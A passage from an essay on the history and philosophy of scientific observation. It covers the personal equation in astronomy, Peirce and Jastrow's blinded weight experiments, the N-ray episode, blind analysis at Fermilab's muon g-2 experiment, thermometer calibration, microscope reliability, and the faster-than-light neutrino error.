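Kepler's camera has a similar background. The historian Stephen Straker traced Kepler's account of the eye to the workshop tradition. Dupré (2012), in *Kepler's optics without hypotheses*, shows that Kepler took his model of how images form from Giovanni Battista Della Porta, and that the model came out of a practical mathematical tradition whose members were not interested in questioning philosophical assumptions about light. Chen-Morris, in *Measuring Shadows*, connects Kepler's optics with widespread Renaissance anxieties about vision. Both could be right, since craftsmen could have supplied the device and anxiety about vision could explain why Kepler trusted it more than Tycho's eyes.

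Some historians give theological explanations based more on hope or God's freedom than on human weakness. Charles Webster argued that English Puritans promoted science because they expected knowledge to increase before the end of the world, as the Book of Daniel seemed to promise. Others have argued that if God was free to make any kind of world, people had to look to find out which kind he made. Harrison objects that Descartes believed in God's freedom as firmly as anyone but still hoped to build a complete and certain science on reason.

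Scientists may also have learned from the law to accept conclusions that were less than certain. Barbara Shapiro has argued that the English idea of a "matter of fact" came from the courts, where juries had to decide what had happened by weighing the evidence of witnesses. Jurors could convict a thief without mathematical certainty, but they had to ask how many people saw the theft, how well placed they were, and whether they had a reason to lie. Early fellows of the Royal Society asked similar questions about reports of experiments, including those with Boyle's air pump. Shapiro's explanation fits these details better than one based on the Fall, because a belief that everybody's faculties are damaged gives no reason to trust one witness more than another.

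## How experiments guard against the observer's own errors

Counting witnesses and asking whether they had a reason to lie helps when some witnesses are more reliable than others. It didn't help at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1795, when two honest men using the same telescope and clock disagreed about when a star crossed a wire.

### Maskelyne, Kinnebrook and Bessel

The two men were Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, and his assistant David Kinnebrook. Mollon and Perkins (1996), in *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796*, explain the "eye-and-ear" method that Maskelyne expected both of them to use. Five vertical wires ran across the telescope's field of view. As a star drifted towards a wire, the observer counted the beats of a clock that ticked once a second, and noted the star's position on the last beat before it crossed the wire and on the first beat after. If the last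 beat before the crossing was the twelfth, and the wire lay four-tenths of the way between the two positions, the star had crossed at 12.4 seconds. The observer timed the star at all five wires and averaged the results.

Maskelyne thought the method was accurate to about a tenth of a second, but Kinnebrook came to record stars 0.8 of a second later than he did. Greenwich set its clock by these observations, and navigators' longitudes depended on that clock. An error of 0.8 of a second moves a ship on the equator by about 370 metres. Averaging over five wires could not remove the error, because someone who is late at every wire is just as late on average. Maskelyne decided that Kinnebrook had fallen into "a vitious way of observing" and dismissed him early in 1796.

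Kinnebrook's letters to his family, which came to light in 1985, suggest other reasons for his dismissal. He had broken one of the telescope's wires, annoyed Maskelyne by writing to the astronomer William Herschel about a comet, and declined to marry a woman whom Maskelyne had urged him to meet. Maskelyne dismissed him within a fortnight of that refusal. But Mollon and Perkins also went through the observatory's notebooks and found that by October 1795 Kinnebrook was rounding most of his readings, and that his timings from wire to wire were much less regular than Maskelyne's had been. They conclude that the stated reason for the dismissal was sound, whatever the real one was. However, rounding to the nearest second produces errors of at most half a second, in both directions, so it can't explain why he was consistently 0.8 seconds late. Lund (2023), in *A Vitious Way of Observing*, adds that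 the letters record months of argument about the observations, and thinks astronomers might have discovered the underlying problem 20 years earlier if Maskelyne had taken his assistant seriously.

Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, who ran the observatory at Königsberg, did take it seriously. In 1819 he still believed that an observer could train himself to time stars correctly, and that he had done so. Hoffmann (2007), in *Constant differences*, quotes the letters and reports in which Bessel changed his mind. Bessel reasoned that Kinnebrook must have wanted to agree with his employer, so the difference between their timings was probably involuntary. He then compared himself with other experienced astronomers. Walbeck timed the stars 1.041 seconds later than Bessel on average, a figure Bessel thought was uncertain by only a few hundredths of a second. Argelander was 1.22 seconds later than Bessel.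 Wilhelm Struve, in Dorpat, was 0.22 seconds earlier than Walbeck, which by subtraction put him 0.80 seconds behind Bessel.

Bessel predicted from these figures that Struve and Argelander would differ by 0.42 seconds when they met. The difference was only about 0.2 seconds, so Struve was now a full second behind Bessel, a larger gap than two years earlier. Bessel wrote to Struve that he himself was certainly not observing correctly, that at least two of the other three were not either, and that none of the four had a better claim to be right than the others, which meant that nobody could rely on absolute times any more.

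Astronomers got round disagreements between observers, which sound like grounds for scepticism, without finding out who was right. If an observer is late by the same amount for every star, the intervals he records between stars are correct. Bernhard Nicolai, who observed at Mannheim, therefore concluded in 1821 that one observer must not take over from another in the middle of a series. Later surveyors who measured the difference in longitude between two observatories had their observers change places halfway through. If one observer is 0.8 of a second later than the other, the first half of the results is 0.8 of a second too high and the second half is too low by the same amount, so the average is right. This works as long as the difference between the observers stays constant.

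Astronomers came to call these differences the personal equation. Nobody has fully explained the 800-millisecond difference at Greenwich. Bessel suspected that the mind takes time to switch between listening and looking, and Mollon and Perkins put such a switch at around 300 milliseconds. Two people who switched in opposite directions might therefore differ by 600 milliseconds, which is too little to account for the whole difference.

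### Peirce and Jastrow's cards

The study of such delays helped create experimental psychology, which soon had to deal with the subtler problem that people can be wrong about what they feel. Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation, held that two stimuli must differ by some minimum before anyone can tell them apart. Charles Peirce suspected that there was no such threshold, and he and his student Joseph Jastrow tested this at Johns Hopkins University.

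In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), Peirce and Jastrow proposed that a signal picks up many small accidental errors on its way from the finger to the brain. If so, someone who compares two nearly equal weights should be right slightly more often than wrong, however small the difference. If there is instead a threshold below which he can't sense a difference, his answers below it should be right only half the time.

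Fechner had experimented on himself, lifting buckets he had filled, and trusted himself to report honestly. Peirce and Jastrow took turns as operator and subject. The subject rested a fingertip against the beam of a converted post-office scale, with a kilogram in the pan. The operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or started with it in place, removed it and put it back. The subject had to say which sequence he had felt. He also rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

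Much of the design kept other information from the subject. A screen hid the operator's movements. A rubber cap kept cold metal off the finger, and the operator lowered the small weight on a stretched rubber thread so that it landed without a noise or a jolt. He shuffled a pack of 25 red and black cards before each set, and the colour of the next card determined whether he began by adding or removing weight. Otherwise the subject might have guessed what the operator would probably do next. Shuffled cards sometimes give long runs of one colour, which might confuse the subject, but Peirce and Jastrow thought it would be worse if he knew that long runs could not happen.

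These are Peirce's results as subject, with added weights of 15, 30 and 60 grams:

| Confidence | Trials | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 102 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 282 | 51 | 82% |
| 0 | 706 | 270 | 62% |

In 706 of the 1,125 trials, Peirce felt that he had no basis for an answer, yet he was right in 436 of them. Someone tossing a coin would do that well less than once in a billion attempts. Jastrow later tried differences of 5, 10 and 20 grams, the smallest of which is only half a per cent of the kilogram. He reported no confidence in 1,560 of 1,675 trials, but about two-thirds of those answers were correct. The errors followed the predicted curve as far down as Peirce and Jastrow could conveniently trace them, although a threshold could still exist at a smaller difference.

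The safeguard was imperfect because each pack held 12 cards of one colour and 13 of the other, so anyone who kept count would have some idea of what was left. Peirce and Jastrow admit in a note that the subject had unconsciously begun to do this, which they say partly explains why the errors in Jastrow's later sets were suspiciously regular. Tossing a coin before each trial would have prevented the problem.

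Cristalli and Jackson (2023) bought a 1912 postal scale and repeated the experiment on themselves, as they report in *From Postal Scale to Psychological Apparatus*. They put a finger under the pan, which hurt, until they found an illustration from the 1890s that showed the right arrangement. Their "guesses" also beat chance, though 600 trials is a small sample and they did not test whether the result for the lightest weight was significant. They describe the original experiment as the first to use both blinding and randomisation thoroughly. Blinding keeps observers or analysts from knowing facts that could bias what they see or report.

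That description is fair for psychology, but an earlier medical trial had done both. Jamison (2019), in *The Entry of Randomized Assignment into the Social Sciences*, describes how a group of citizens in Nuremberg tested a homeopathic salt remedy in 1835. They numbered 100 vials of melted snow, mixed them up, added the remedy to half and sealed the list of which were which. Neither the volunteers nor those who handed out the vials knew what was in them, and the remedy had no apparent effect. Jamison also rejects the view that Peirce's cards served only to hide the order from the subject. An increase in pressure is easier to feel than a decrease, so one order was easier to identify than the other, and shuffling ensured that the two did not also differ in some other way, such as how tired the subject was.

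Seventeen years before this experiment, Peirce had told philosophers not to pretend to doubt what they did not doubt in their hearts. In the experiment he really did doubt perception, because he had a reason to, and he used that reason to decide what to build. For example, if a subject might hear the weight land, he needed a quieter way to lower it.

The result also bears on Descartes's claim that he certainly *seemed* to feel heat, even if there was no fire. Peirce and Jastrow found that people can attend to their sensations and report no difference between them, yet still be guided by the difference when they answer. A follower of Descartes could reply that the claim covers only sensations a person notices. That reply protects the claim, but psychologists still can't treat people's reports of what they feel as complete.

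### The prism in the dark

In 1903 René Blondlot, a French physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. The rays supposedly made a small electric spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint very slightly brighter. According to the American Physical Society's article *September 1904*, many other scientists soon reported seeing them, and hundreds of papers followed. Many more saw nothing. Blondlot's supporters answered that the doubters' eyes were not sensitive enough. This was plausible, since Bessel had shown that competent observers differ, but it meant that no failure to see N-rays could count as evidence against the rays.

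Robert Wood, an American physicist who had tried and failed to detect N-rays, visited Nancy in 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, reprinted in Kook Science's *N ray*. When Wood could not see the spark brighten, his hosts blamed his eyes. So he asked them to watch the screen and call out when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They reported changes while his hand was still, and the changes they reported while it moved did not correspond to its movements.

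The most famous test involved an aluminium prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. The experimenter located the bright lines by moving a thin strip of phosphorescent paint across the spectrum. Wood quietly removed the prism in the dark, but to the experimenter the lines seemed to stay where they were. Later Wood asked three times which way round he had put the prism, and all three answers were wrong. That alone proves little, since a guesser would get all three wrong one time in eight. Finally, he replaced a steel file, which was supposed to emit the rays, with a piece of wood of the same size. His colleague still found that a dim clock face became clearer when Wood held up the substitute.

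Blondlot's side also had photographs in which the spark looked brighter with the rays than without them. Wood saw that bias could still affect the result, even though a camera recorded it. The experimenter built up each pair of images in five-second exposures, moving the plate back and forth by hand, and he knew which position was which. If he held the plate half a second longer on one side each time, that image would get ten per cent more light.

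To settle the matter, Wood proposed making two identical sealed screens, one with wet paper inside and one with dry, because water was supposed to block N-rays. One person would choose the screen for each photograph and record the choice, and another, who did not know which screen it was, would expose the plate. He suggested using the same screen several times in a row, so that the second person could not assume it had changed. Within months of his letter almost nobody believed in N-rays, though Blondlot went on studying them for years.

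### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Modern physicists rarely have to judge a faint glow by eye, but they can still go wrong in deciding which data to discard, how to correct for known problems and when to stop looking for mistakes. The chemist tested her faulty thermometer because its reading of 81.0 °C disagreed with the published tables. If a second fault had cancelled the first, she would have got 78.4 °C and accepted it without checking. People who look for errors only when a result surprises them will tend to publish results that match their expectations.

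In a blind analysis, the analyst makes such decisions before she learns the answer. A colleague could add a secret number to all the chemist's boiling points before she saw them. She would test the thermometer, choose which runs to keep and set her margin of error, and only then subtract the number. Frank Dunnington used a similar method when he measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio in the early 1930s. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus, so he had his machinist keep the exact angle from him until he had finished the analysis.

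The muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, did this with a clock. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet, whose strength is described by a number called g. Physicists can predict very precisely how far g exceeds 2, so a mismatch between prediction and measurement might reveal unknown particles. In the experiment, muons circled a ring in a magnetic field, and their magnetic axis turned relative to their direction of travel, making one full turn about every 4.4 millionths of a second. Detectors around the ring counted particles from the muons' decay, and the count rose and fell with each turn. The frequency of this rise and fall, combined with the strength of the field, gives g − 2.

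A frequency is a number of turns in a given time, so the result depended on how fast the experiment's clock ticked. Two physicists from outside the collaboration set the clock to a frequency that they kept secret. The analysts could count ticks per turn precisely, but they didn't know how many ticks made up a second. This left the result uncertain by about 25 parts per million either way, while the disagreement they were looking for between earlier measurements and theory was only about 2 parts per million. Several teams analysed the same data, each with an additional secret offset of its own, so that they could not influence one another towards agreement.

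In February 2021, after voting to reveal the frequency, the collaboration's members learned their first result. It agreed with an experiment from 20 years earlier and disagreed with the standard prediction. The final result, in June 2025, used all the data, had an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion and confirmed the earlier figure. By then, theorists had revised their prediction using new calculations, and it no longer clearly disagreed with the measurement. If the experimenters had let the old prediction influence them, their result would have moved towards a number that the theorists later gave up.

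If the teams had misunderstood their magnet, they would all have got the same wrong answer even with the clock kept secret. Blinding guards against errors that come from what people know or hope for, but it has no effect on faults in the equipment.

### Does blinding change results?

Some medical trials show how much an observer's bias can matter in practice, because two sets of assessors judged the same outcome, one knowing which patients had received the treatment and one not. In 2012, the Danish researcher Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and his colleagues reported on 21 such trials with yes-or-no outcomes, most of which called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36 per cent on average, measured as an odds ratio (the odds of a good outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it). In a second review, in 2013, assessors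 who knew who had been treated and rated patients on a scale exaggerated the effect by 68 per cent. Both figures have wide margins of error.

A small disagreement between the assessors is enough to produce this. Suppose that 60 of 100 treated patients recover, and 50 of 100 untreated ones. The odds ratio is 1.5. Now suppose that an assessor who hopes the treatment works counts three more treated patients as recovered and three fewer untreated ones. This changes the verdict on only 3 per cent of the patients, but it raises the odds ratio to about 1.9. He could easily do this honestly, by deciding a few borderline cases in the treatment's favour.

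Luke Holman and colleagues found a similar pattern in biology in 2015. They used software to search many life sciences papers and found that blinding was uncommon and that studies without it tended to report stronger effects. They also compared 83 matched pairs of similar studies in evolutionary biology and found that effects were on average about a quarter larger without blinding.

By contrast, the 2020 MetaBLIND study by Helene Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found hardly any difference, on average, between trials that used blinding and those that did not. It compared them across 142 meta-analyses, each of which combines trials of a similar question. For outcomes that require judgement, trials whose assessors knew the treatment exaggerated its effect by about 2 per cent, with a margin of error from a 23 per cent exaggeration to a 24 per cent understatement.

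The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An average exaggeration of 15 per cent would fit within the margins of both MetaBLIND and the 2012 review. Hróbjartsson's blind and non-blind assessors judged the same patients, so little except knowledge of the treatment could explain why they disagreed. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which may also have differed in their doses, patients and rigour. Many trials labelled blind are not blind in practice, because patients and doctors can guess the treatment from its side effects, and this makes the blind and non-blind groups more alike than their labels suggest. However, researchers probably use two sets of assessors when they already expect bias, so Hróbjartsson's trials may show more bias than there is elsewhere. An assessor who worries about favouring the new drug may also judge it too harshly, and such errors partly cancel out the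 opposite bias in an average over many trials.

Holman's comparison has the same weakness as MetaBLIND's. Laboratories that use blinding may be more careful in general, which might account for some of the difference. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) combined the results of many studies like MetaBLIND and concluded that trials do tend to overestimate effects when patients and assessors know who received which treatment.

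Hróbjartsson's comparisons are the best evidence that knowing the treatment changes what assessors report, because blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to assume that every unblinded trial is wrong by a third. Blinding matters less for the person who counts deaths than for the person who scores pain. A chemist with a digital thermometer probably benefits most from blinding when she decides which runs to discard.

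### What the checks take for granted

All these methods rely on some perceptions to check others. Bessel could not trust his timing of a star to within a second, but he trusted himself to hear the clock and to read Walbeck's figures. Peirce distrusted his sense of how the pressure had changed, and relied on Jastrow to see whether a card was red or black. Wood's trick worked because he could feel the prism in his hand in the dark and hear the other man report what he saw. The work at Fermilab also relied on perception, because somebody eventually had to read out a number.

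Blinding also requires one person to know a fact that another doesn't. It doesn't protect against a matched deception, because the deceiver would know any number that a colleague kept from the chemist.

A blind test could help against cruder forms of radical doubt. Suppose a chemist suspects that she is dreaming and that her dream shows her whatever she expects to see. She can't expect the right answer if she doesn't know what it is. Schwitzgebel's experiments on solipsism relied on this when Moore kept the rule behind his lists secret until the end. If blind results keep agreeing with records the chemist has not yet seen, something other than her expectations is producing them. She still has to trust her memory of what she wrote down before she saw those records.

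## How instruments come to be trusted

A chemist with a digital thermometer needs her eyes only to read the display. She can be short-sighted and a poor judge of heat and still tell 78 from 81. If she doubts the result, she mostly doubts the thermometer. The philosopher John Norton argues in *Experience generalized* that science loses nothing by relying on instruments this way, because the authority of experience comes from an unbroken physical connection to the thing observed, not from human sense organs. A thermometer can provide that connection as well as an eye can. But someone has to find out whether the connection is a good one, and a new instrument may be better than anything available to check it against.

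### Galileo in Bologna

In April 1610, Galileo demonstrated his telescope in Bologna, a few weeks after announcing that Jupiter had four moons. The astronomer Antonio Magini and his assistant Martin Horky were there, and according to IMSS's *Martin Horky*, both suspected that the moons were an optical illusion. In a letter to Kepler, recounted in *Martin Horky vs Galileo*, Horky said the telescope worked miracles on earthly objects but showed stars that did not exist. He also argued, much less convincingly, that the moons would have no purpose because astrologers had already accounted for every heavenly body that influences the Earth.

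Anyone could test the telescope on the ground. At a dinner in Galileo's honour on a hill in Rome in 1611, the other guests used it to read an inscription on the Lateran basilica, across the city. They could then walk over and read it with the naked eye. This was good evidence that the telescope didn't invent everything it showed, but Horky had already granted that it worked on earthly things, and nobody could check its view of Jupiter by going there. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Birthday, Galileo's Telescope* explains the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's point that Galileo had no theory of how his telescope worked and that nobody had shown it could be trusted on the sky. Aristotle's followers had a positive reason to question whether an instrument that worked on Earth would also work on the heavens, because they thought the heavens were made of a different substance.

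Horky was right that telescopes can mislead people about stars. A star is so distant that it should look like a point, but light spreads out as it passes through a telescope, so the star appears as a small disc. Urban Astronomer's *Galileo a bad scientist?* notes that nobody knew this in Galileo's day. Reading inscriptions in Rome would never have revealed the error. Suppose an astronomer saw a disc 5 seconds of arc wide and assumed that the star was as big as the Sun, which is about 1,900 seconds wide in our sky. He would conclude that the star was about 380 times as far away as the Sun, when even the nearest star is about 270,000 times as far.

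The moons' behavior provided better evidence. A flaw in the lens should have put the same spots beside other bright objects, but these stayed with Jupiter and changed places in a regular pattern from night to night. Other people also needed to see them, but Galileo kept his most powerful telescopes from other astronomers and withheld information about how to build them, according to the historian Mario Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly*. Kepler borrowed a telescope that Galileo had sent to a nobleman. He and his companions each drew Jupiter's surroundings in chalk without seeing the others' drawings, and then compared them.

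### Calibrating a thermometer

A thermometer maker can mark 0 where the instrument's liquid stops in melting ice and 100 where it stops in boiling water at standard pressure, then divide the space between the marks into a hundred equal parts. Someone who has a trusted thermometer can then compare the new one with it at several temperatures in between and write down a correction for each.

But the first makers had no trusted thermometer, and dividing the tube equally assumes that the liquid expands equally for every degree. Lecture notes from NYU on Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* show what happens with three different liquids. Each row gives their readings at the same temperature:

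| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because their maker marked them that way. At most one of the liquids can be expanding evenly. To find out which, if any, he would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which he can't learn without a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. It arises when scientists infer a quantity they can't observe from one they can, using a law they could test only if they already knew the hidden quantity.

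In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid the problem by mixing equal amounts of hot and cold water. If one is at 0 degrees and the other at 100, the mixture should be at 50, and he found that mercury thermometers came closest to this reading. But the test assumes that warming water from 10 to 11 degrees takes as much heat as warming it from 90 to 91, and nobody could check that without a thermometer.

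In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type that differed in some detail of their construction. If their readings differed, they could not all be right, whatever the true temperature was. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) reports that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures. Thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of one another.

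Regnault had a good reason to prefer air, but he had not shown that air expands evenly, and his tests reached only about 340 °C. He could always have varied something else. Mapping Ignorance says that scientists eventually had to use trained judgement to decide that the agreement was good enough to support further work.

Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast puts it, scientists start from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it. People first trusted thermometers because they rose when things felt hotter. Scientists could then use thermometers to find errors in touch. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, but a thermometer gives one reading. Better thermometers showed that the boiling point of water varies with air pressure, so makers had to correct one of the points on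 which they had based the scale. In the nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat to define temperature without relying on any particular substance, and physicists used his definition to correct even the air thermometer.

Sometimes scientists had to abandon an instrument. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them, and concluded that cast iron melts at nearly 18,000 °F. The modern figure is around 2,200 °F. His critics used several other methods. Each was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own", according to Chang (quoted by NYU), and their main strength was that their results agreed with each other.

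This history does not provide the unquestionable starting point that a sceptic may want, but Chang's account explains how people could improve their thermometers without one.

### The same dots in two microscopes

In 1800, the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. Hacking's *Microscopes* (1983) calls this perfectly sensible, because the instruments of the time mostly showed their own distortions. In the 1860s, biologists were still debating whether certain globules, which were in fact produced by the microscope, belonged to living tissue.

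Hacking describes how a biologist can settle today whether a microscope is producing what it shows. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dark dots called dense bodies. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope was producing them. The experimenters fixed slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then stained the slices with a fluorescent dye and photographed them through a light microscope. They used the letters to find the same part of the same cell in both sets of pictures. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes Skaer knew that he had been wrong.

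The electron microscope sends electrons through the specimen, while the fluorescence microscope picks up light that the stain gives off. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes kept producing the same false pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that a cell has 100 places where a dot could appear and each microscope put ten dots there at random. The two patterns would match completely about once in 17 trillion attempts.

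This assumes that the two microscopes' errors are independent. If cutting or fixing the slices had produced the dots, they could have appeared in both pictures. Hacking's comparison is therefore excellent evidence that the electron microscope did not create the dots, but weaker evidence that they exist in a living platelet. He accepts that the comparison is not conclusive, and he gives other reasons for trusting microscopes, such as the fact that researchers can inject fluid into one part of a cell and watch what happens.

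Hacking also argues from how the grid is made. The manufacturer draws a large lettered grid in ink, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result. Under a dozen kinds of microscope, the tiny disc shows the same squares and letters as the drawing. Hacking says that to deny it really is a grid, you would have to believe in a "Cartesian demon of the microscope".

### Van Fraassen's rainbow

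Van Fraassen trusts his eyes, but he counts a thing as observable only if people could perceive it without instruments. Jupiter's moons qualify because we could travel there and look, but blood platelets are too small to see with the naked eye at any distance.

Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, compares a microscope's images to rainbows. You and I can both photograph a rainbow, but it appears in different places in our photographs because there is no coloured arch in the sky. He calls the rainbow a "public hallucination". A tree's reflection in a pond is a public hallucination too, but it is also a picture of something real, which we can confirm by looking at the tree. With a paramecium, a single-celled creature he considers too small to be observable, we have only the image. Van Fraassen allows that the image may be a picture of something real, but he thinks we can reasonably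 decline to believe that it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* gives van Fraassen's replies to Hacking. Hacking says we know the tiny grid is a grid because we made it that way, but he is assuming that the manufacturer succeeded, which is the point in dispute. And the argument from coincidence works only if a persistent similarity must have a true explanation, which van Fraassen denies. Seager (2022), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, calls the reply to Hacking "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying", which seems fair. Marc Alspector-Kelly objects that when we look directly at a tree, we also take for granted a relation between the tree and our experience of it. If we may do that for trees, van Fraassen needs to explain why we may not do it for paramecia.

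A biologist who agreed with van Fraassen would have little reason to change her experiments. Feser (2026) quotes his view that microscopes are useful because they track "significant regularities in the phenomena". She would still compare two microscopes, because a pattern that only one of them produces is a poor guide to what another will show. She would also use the theory of platelets to plan her work and predict her results, but she would not have to believe that platelets exist. Van Fraassen's view would therefore change what it means for her to accept a theory.

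### Many routes to one number

Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen. Jean Perrin's experiments with particles in a liquid gave one way to calculate it. He supposed that each grain behaved like a very large molecule, with the same average energy of motion. Gravity pulls the grains down while their jostling spreads them out, so they become scarcer with height, as air does. If each grain weighs w in the liquid and their number falls by half over a height h, then

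N = RT ln 2 / (wh)

where T is the absolute temperature and R is a constant that physicists can measure in ordinary gases. For grains that weigh 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons and become half as common every 30 micrometres, N comes to about 7 × 10²³ at room temperature.

N can also be calculated from electrical measurements. Releasing a gram of hydrogen from a solution takes about 96,500 coulombs of charge, and each hydrogen ion carries about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 6.0 × 10²³. Perrin also used results from radioactivity and the blue of the sky, and in 1913 he listed more than a dozen values of N, between about 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. Nearly all were higher than the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³, but it would be very odd for values from such different phenomena to agree even this well if there were no molecules.

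In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, van Fraassen (2008) argues that this misdescribes what Perrin achieved. Calculating N from resin grains requires assuming that liquids consist of molecules and that the grains behave like them. Perrin called the second assumption plausible but admitted that he could not assert it without hesitation. He also treated molecules as hard, elastic balls, a model that physicists already knew to be inadequate. According to van Fraassen, Perrin gave the theory "empirical grounding" by connecting its hidden quantities to measurements and showing that different measurements gave the same values. This made the theory better to work with, and van Fraassen sees no need to add that Perrin proved molecules exist.

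Van Fraassen agrees that the measurements could have disagreed. He adopts the philosopher Clark Glymour's condition that a test counts only if another possible result would have refuted the hypothesis. Atomic theory had failed such tests before. When Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, the results clashed with the theory so badly that in 1836 he wanted to erase the word "atom" from science. Later, a simple model of gas molecules predicted a heat capacity ratio of 1.67, but experiments gave 1.4. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell said that this discrepancy overturned the whole hypothesis.

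Assuming that molecules exist did not guarantee that experiments with resin grains and electrolysis would give the same value for Avogadro's number, so their agreement strongly favours molecules over a world in which nothing plays the role of molecules. It can't favour them over a world that behaves in every observable way as if molecules existed, just as perception can't favour a real world over a deception that produces the same experiences.

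### Neutrinos that arrived too soon

In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, seemed to have travelled faster than light. They had gone 730 kilometres from CERN in Geneva to a detector under an Italian mountain, a trip that would take light about 2.4 thousandths of a second. The result was based on more than 15,000 neutrinos (CERN, 2011). According to Live Science's *Loose Cable Explains Faulty 'Faster-than-light' Neutrino Result*, they arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would, and did so again in a repeat run in November.

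Hardly anyone wanted to give up relativity on this evidence, and even the team suspected a mistake. They had to check the distance, the departure time and the arrival time. The arrival time depended on an underground clock, which received a GPS signal through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre. Sioli (2012) reports that when the team remeasured the delay in the fibre that winter, it differed from their earlier figure by 74 nanoseconds. Someone had not connected the fibre properly to the clock. The signal reached the clock late, so the clock ran behind and recorded each neutrino as arriving too early.

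The team also found that the clock's frequency was wrong by about one part in eight million. Strassler, a physicist who followed the case on his blog, explained that this fault would have made the neutrinos seem late. It therefore cancelled part of the error caused by the fibre. If it had cancelled all of it, the neutrinos would have appeared to travel at the expected speed, and the team would have had much less reason to check the connection.

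After both corrections, the 2011 neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, which was within the margin of error, according to figures that Histspec posted on Physics Forums. In June 2012, CERN (2012) announced that OPERA and three other experiments under the same mountain had all measured a speed consistent with that of light.

The physicists could find the fault because their doubt, unlike doubt about a demon, gave them particular things to check.

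### Checking perception with perception

The people who traced OPERA's fault relied on their eyes. William Alston raised this sort of dependence as a general problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an argument as epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source.

A chemist might list a thousand times she thought she saw a flask and was right. Alston accepts that a good track record is strong evidence of reliability, and he requires perception to work only in the situations we normally meet, not in a world run by a demon. But the chemist knows the flasks were there only because she saw them, so her list relies on the sense it is meant to test. Vogel's driver tested her petrol gauge in the same way. Alston argues that we can't avoid this circularity with any of our basic sources of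 belief, including memory and reasoning. He then tried to show that relying on them is at least practically rational, while Ernest Sosa appealed to how well our beliefs fit together. *Circularity and Stability* argues that neither approach provides an independent check on these sources.

The chemist's list is worthless as a test because, unlike many checks in science, it could not have failed. Regnault's mercury thermometers did disagree, Dumas's vapours did give the wrong densities, and Skaer expected his two sets of pictures to differ. When a check that could have failed succeeds, the agreement is evidence of reliability, even though the scientist uses her eyes to see it.

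To see how strong this evidence can be, suppose she has two instruments that are either both accurate or both produce numbers between 1 and 100 at random. She thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that they are accurate. Accurate instruments would always match when measuring the same sample, while random ones would match only one time in a hundred. If both show the same number, say 37, her credence that they are accurate rises to about 50 per cent. If they match again on a different sample, it rises to 99 per cent.

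She can reason in the same way about her sight and touch, which would rarely agree about the shape of a flask if they erred at random. To do so, she has to trust her memory of the earlier comparisons and start with some credence in her senses, however small. If she starts with none, no amount of agreement will raise it, and a strong sceptic will say that she has no reason to start with any. Agreement is also no evidence against a deception that makes both senses give the same false report.

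Outside philosophy, the more common danger is that two checks share a fault. OPERA's repeat run in November agreed with the first result, but the same badly connected fibre had distorted the timing in both runs.

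## What replication can rule out, and what it cannot

How much a replication shows depends on what the experimenters change. OPERA's team kept the badly connected clock when it repeated its measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* mentions a survey that found 79 types of replication, but these differ mainly in whether the experimenters change the sample, the laboratory or the whole method.

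| What changes | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample | A chance result | A faulty instrument |
| The laboratory, staff and equipment | A faulty instrument, a careless or dishonest experimenter | A flaw in the procedure |
| The method | A flaw in the procedure | A mistake that both methods share |

If the chemist who got 81.0 °C for ethanol boils ten more samples with the same thermometer, she learns that the reading was not a fluke, but her result is still 2.6 degrees too high. Another laboratory, using a different thermometer, would probably get 78.4 °C. But a liquid can get hotter than its boiling point before it starts to boil, especially in a smooth, clean flask, so every laboratory that follows the same instructions might get a result that is too high. She can avoid this error by measuring ethanol's vapour pressure at several temperatures and working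 out the temperature at which it equals atmospheric pressure.

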